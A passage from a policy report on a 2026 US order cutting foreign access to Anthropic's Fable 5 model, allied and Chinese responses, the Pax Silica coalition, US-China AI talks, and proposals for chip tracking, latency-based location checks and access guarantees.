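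Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This history makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove that the June order was a punishment.

The order was also poorly matched to its stated purpose. It targeted intelligence services in a few countries but applied equally to users in Britain, Japan and China. A spy using a stolen American identity might have passed a nationality check, and the eventual solution was a better safeguard that applied to everyone. A short worldwide pause to build that safeguard would have been easier to defend than a rule about citizenship. In practice the order worked much like one, though nobody could have known on 12 June how long it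 would last.

### How allies and Chinese developers responded

Most users lost little. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so they went back to their previous models or to a competitor's. Organizations that defended computer networks had more to lose. Anthropic had given institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to an earlier version of Mythos. According to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access at the start of June, the first EU body to do so. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among those the order cut off.

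The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said "We are a trusted partner" (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The order was especially awkward for the Commission because the Commission was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

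Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that he also warned that the United States would ultimately damage its own AI companies if it could turn off access overnight. Clayton and colleagues make the same argument in their model of coercion.

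Macron wanted both continued access and a workaround. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks about supplying the models through "trusted partners". Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice president of the European Commission, said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration herself. Europeans had to negotiate with the American government because Anthropic could not restore their access on its own.

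On 30 June, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a different proposal, to host Anthropic in Europe. Moving Anthropic's servers there would give European governments more power over the buildings and the data. But as long as Anthropic was an American company, the US government could still order it to stop serving foreigners, just as it could give orders to Oracle about Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud.

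Chinese developers used the shutdown to advertise open-weight models. Z.ai, also known as Knowledge Atlas, released its GLM-5.2 model and said that a few rules should not be able to take away the most advanced AI. The company's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). The rise reflects investors' expectations more than customers' behavior. Chinese models were already popular, and in the week of the order they took the top four places on OpenRouter.

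### Announcements and actual changes by December

Much of what European governments offered after the order was a promise or an older plan. The European Commission had published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package called for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not decided how to fund it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the shutdown a "wake-up call" and proposed ways to make Europe more independent. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, from October, Reiners (2026) still thought the shutdown had strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI.

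Futurum Group's *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* describes a multi-billion-dollar deal in which Microsoft will use computing capacity that Mistral, the leading French AI developer, is building in Europe. The deal helps Mistral pay for datacenters, but it leaves Europe dependent on American technology because the chips come from Nvidia. The main customer is also American. It is unclear whether the deal was related to the June order.

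Some companies had spread their risk before the order. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters at a conference the week after the order that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Siemens used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as well as American models. The order and rising prices also led banks outside the United States to start looking for more suppliers, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*.

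Adding a supplier is much easier than giving one up. Experts interviewed in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said that most European businesses still chose AI mainly for its performance and price. They expected companies to resist a fully European system if it cost more or worked worse. Supporters of buying European reply that local suppliers won't catch up until they have more customers.

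By December, the order had therefore affected political arguments more clearly than purchases. But six months is too short to judge the longer-term effect. Germany took about four years to replace its British cable supplier on the Atlantic route, and it had begun planning before the Boer War censorship.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers also restrict access without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) notes that the company promoted the model's cybersecurity abilities as unprecedented. Project Glasswing let defenders look for weaknesses before attackers had similar tools, but it also let a private company decide which foreign institutions got this advantage.

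Government and company decisions are sometimes hard to separate. On 26 June OpenAI released a new model only to a small group of organizations whose names it had shared with the American government. The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it, as it had with Anthropic.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies that are more than half owned by businesses from China or other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. The rule excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

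One reason for excluding Chinese developers is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing the strong model's weights. The developer can add useful skills to its model more cheaply this way, but it still needs chips and a base model to train.

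In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, according to The Next Web (2026). A single such exchange can look like normal use, so a developer has to search for patterns across many accounts. Telegraph cable companies did not have this problem, because customers could not copy a cable by using it.

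Fable 5 also had safeguards that limited its use for developing other advanced language models. At first Anthropic did not tell users when these safeguards were operating. It apologized within two days and made them visible, but kept the restriction. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, said Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their work. If Anthropic applies the same limits everywhere, they could also hinder French or Korean developers trying to reduce their countries' dependence on American AI.

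Another condition made interception easier. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This was a reasonable security measure, but it created records that an American court or agency could demand.

Company policies can change faster than laws, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5. A customer who loses access may have no independent body to appeal to, but can usually switch to another developer.

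### Open-weight models as insurance

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a user who has already downloaded it and has the chips to run it. Orange, the French telecommunications company, compared running a Chinese model on European computers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The data also stay with the user. Chinese open-weight models were cheap as well. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

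This insurance does not replace everything a user might lose. Gordon puts DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of American models from February and March 2026, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders. That gap would hardly matter for many office tasks, but it was more important in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, with leading closed models. In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in a web browser component. In another, they tried to move through a simulated company network in 32 steps.

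| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that gave the model full freedom to run its own code | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs through the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The institutes turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. The difference is therefore a better measure of what a government or trusted partner could lose than of what a member of the public could lose. It also supports part of the American case for controls, since a hostile service could not download an equally capable model. But Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models and completed the network once, so the advantage that controls protect may not last long.

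Open-weight models also need chips. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 H100s. A government could easily buy 18 chips, but it would need many more to serve a large number of users at once.

Dependence on China is a less obvious weakness. Octave Klaba, the chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in June that only Chinese models were left in open source. He was exaggerating, because Siemens was using Nvidia's open Nemotron model, and Mistral also publishes open weights. But many of the strongest open-weight models did come from China. The Chinese government, which has required licenses for mineral exports, could forbid its developers to publish new models. The developers could also keep their best models closed to earn more from them.

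Neither decision would affect copies that users already had, so open-weight models protect users better against a sudden loss of service than against falling behind. A ministry could keep translating documents with the same model for years, but a team defending a power grid would be in more danger as attackers obtained newer models.

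## Agreements and proposals for shared control of AI computing

No AI agreement yet gives dependent states part ownership of a shared system and votes on how to run it, as Intelsat did for its members. The nearest equivalents are Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on supply chains, and a dialogue between the United States and China. Neither stops the United States from withholding chips or ordering a company to switch off a model. Researchers have proposed agreements that would go further.

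### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and datacenters. Japan welcomed the initiative in a joint statement of 11 December (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the coalition, said it had 24 members by June 2026 (Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Members include South Korea, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and Panama, but not Canada or Mexico.

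In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members agree to cooperate on investment security, trusted networks and reducing "excessive dependencies". They promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no quantities, deadlines, votes, inspections or penalties, and each government enforces its own laws. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduced no new semiconductor policies.

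On 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable because of the American order, the European Union announced that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the coalition as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". The signature shows that Europe wanted to join the coalition, but it doesn't show that membership protected Europe, and the declaration gave European officials no procedure for challenging the order.

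Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security.

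Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* reported that the signatories want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies. The list would have more effect if the Netherlands and Taiwan also adopted it, since they control the most concentrated steps in chipmaking, but neither was among the ten signatories. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

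The coalition's funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), public records did not show by mid-November whether the department had spent any of this money.

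Pax Silica has already caused resentment, including in the Philippines, which was supposed to benefit. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there protested against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) responded that the signatories were building an "exclusive small circle".

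### The dialogue between the United States and China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

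The quoted passages do not define an incident or require either side to report one. They also do not mention chips or access to models.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but most of what they added was spoken. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

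The incident channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Other countries would benefit too, but they are not part of the dialogue and gain no control over their own supplies.

### Three proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries buy advanced chips in large quantities only if they followed common safety rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to track such chips much as they track nuclear material. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access to the leading models.

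| Proposal | Who would decide | What dependent states would receive | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | An international agency would judge compliance, and supplier states would withhold chips | Permission to import chips in large quantities | A chip registry, audits and location checks |
| Chip tracking (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Governments that license chip sales | Less risk of chips reaching hostile groups | Sales records, inspections and location checks |
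| Access guarantees (Woodward and Rogoyski) | The producing state and the dependent state, by negotiation | Continued use of leading models | Users would notice a loss of service at once |

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Belfield's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An equivalent agency for AI would set safeguards and check whether countries applied them. Under national law, a developer might have to notify its government before a very large training run, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. A country that failed the agency's checks could not import large numbers of advanced chips until it complied.

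The agreement would need only a few suppliers to take part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues they would have reason to join because none would want a "compute haven", a country whose weak rules attracted dangerous projects. Losing supplies would also be a serious threat, since a country with only its old chips would soon fall behind.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin among American allies, without China. That would make agreement easier, but it would leave out the only other country with developers near the frontier.

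Each chip would have a unique number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry to help detect smuggling. Belfield suggests starting with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors could compare the registry with the chips in a datacenter.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If an owner had secretly moved 5,000 of a datacenter's 100,000 chips, an inspector who asked to see 100 at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only 100 chips, the chance would be about 10 percent. Random audits are therefore good at catching diversions large enough for a major training run, but they would usually miss small ones.

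### Tracking chips like nuclear material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus less on rewarding good regulation and more on keeping chips from terrorists and hostile states. Under their proposal, governments would license sales of advanced chips, record where the chips are and inspect the places that hold them. The chips' built-in software could also help check their location.

The comparison with nuclear material works well for supply but less well for use. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. However, someone who wants uranium for a weapon has to obtain it, while someone who wants computing power can rent it from another country without obtaining any chips. Tracking also does not guarantee supply, so a dependent state could accept all the inspections and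 still be unable to buy chips.

### How location checks work

In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). One verification method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The limit is somewhat larger if part of the route is by radio, which is faster. The chip's owner can delay the answer but cannot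 speed up the signal, and so cannot make a distant chip appear nearby.

A chip in Beijing would need almost 80 milliseconds to answer a server in Frankfurt. Belfield puts the difference in response time between a chip in Europe and one in China at a few microseconds. This is far too small, because it would correspond to a distance of a few hundred meters.

The method has several limits:

- It gives a maximum distance, not an address. A server in Hanoi that received an answer in three milliseconds would know only that the chip was within about 300 kilometers, an area that includes part of southern China.
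- A late answer does not prove that anyone has moved the chip, because the network may be busy or the cable route indirect. Repeated tests from several servers would help.
- A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no answer at all.
- If someone extracted the secret key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place.
- The check does not reveal who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in China were renting it.

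A location check does not identify who is renting a chip's computing power. This is the most important limit for current American policy, because Chinese companies probably get more computing power from foreign rentals than from smuggling. Cloud companies would also need to check their customers' identities.

### Guaranteed access for allies

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June 2026 "without any contractual remedy". A guarantee could provide one, for example by requiring several weeks' notice, continued service for hospitals and power companies, or compensation.

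The dependent state would easily notice a broken promise, because the service would stop, but it would have difficulty making the producing state restore service. The dependent state could also cheat by letting unauthorized people use its access, so the producing state would probably demand some monitoring in return.

### A permanent hierarchy

A suppliers' agreement could make the present inequality harder to change. Belfield expects critics to say, as they do of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly separates countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology from those that are not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent new conditions. Some commentators are already suspicious of Pax Silica, calling it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

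Belfield replies that export controls have already created a hierarchy, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a clear path to access. This argument was convincing for China in 2024, when the controls offered it no such path. It is less convincing for the Gulf states, which have since negotiated large imports without joining any international safety regime. An agreement would add a condition to those imports, though it might also make the Gulf states' supply less dependent on the next American president.

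Helberg describes Pax Silica as a "two-way street" in which members help set priorities. But members have no votes, so they can influence American decisions only by persuasion or by having something the United States needs. An agency that judged compliance under published rules would be an improvement, provided the suppliers did not control it.

### Guarantees in a crisis

A government is most likely to break a guarantee during a war or a security scare, when its ally may need access most. The radio treaties could force Marconi's company to connect with its rivals because governments had legal power over the company, but no government has comparable power over the United States.

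Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries supplement guarantees by keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling capacity with their neighbors, and improving basic cybersecurity. A guarantee would then need to hold only until users could switch to alternatives. Chatham House also recommends that like-minded countries spread their digital infrastructure so that no single actor controls every layer.

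Some forms of chip control would weaken that protection. Belfield describes chips that need regular electronic approval and slow down or stop without it. This would discourage smuggling, because a stolen chip would soon be useless. It would also let whoever issued the approvals shut down a foreign government's own datacenter, which an embargo on new chips cannot do.

Multiparty control, another feature on Belfield's list, might reduce the danger if several countries had to agree before anyone could disable a chip. But suppliers could then act less quickly against a thief. Dependent states would have good reason to refuse remote shutdown unless they shared control of it.

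### Verification and surveillance

Chatham House argues that people will get around any single point of control, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It therefore proposes adding layers of control: thresholds for training, identity checks for cloud customers, and limits on who can send requests to a model, what they can request, and how many requests they can send. Belfield concedes that the case for a Secure Chips Agreement would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on large amounts of computing power.

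Each layer makes cheating harder but requires more information about users. A registry would show which countries and companies were building up computing power. Checking individual requests could mean reading them, which is interception even if done for safety. The planned cargo system in Panama raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it would combine companies' shipping and customs records. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see those data and how a company could correct a mistake.

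Fear of inspection has blocked agreements before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets.

Belfield proposes collecting as little information as possible. Inspectors would visit only the largest datacenters and check randomly chosen chips only for tampering. For routine monitoring, an auditor could send a chip a mathematical puzzle that the chip could solve on time only if it were not doing other work. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

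This would protect the content of a user's work, but not its timing or scale. If thousands of chips in a defense ministry's datacenter became busy on the same day, a foreign intelligence service could learn something useful. Countries might accept this risk more readily if an international agency held the records and published only whether each country had complied.
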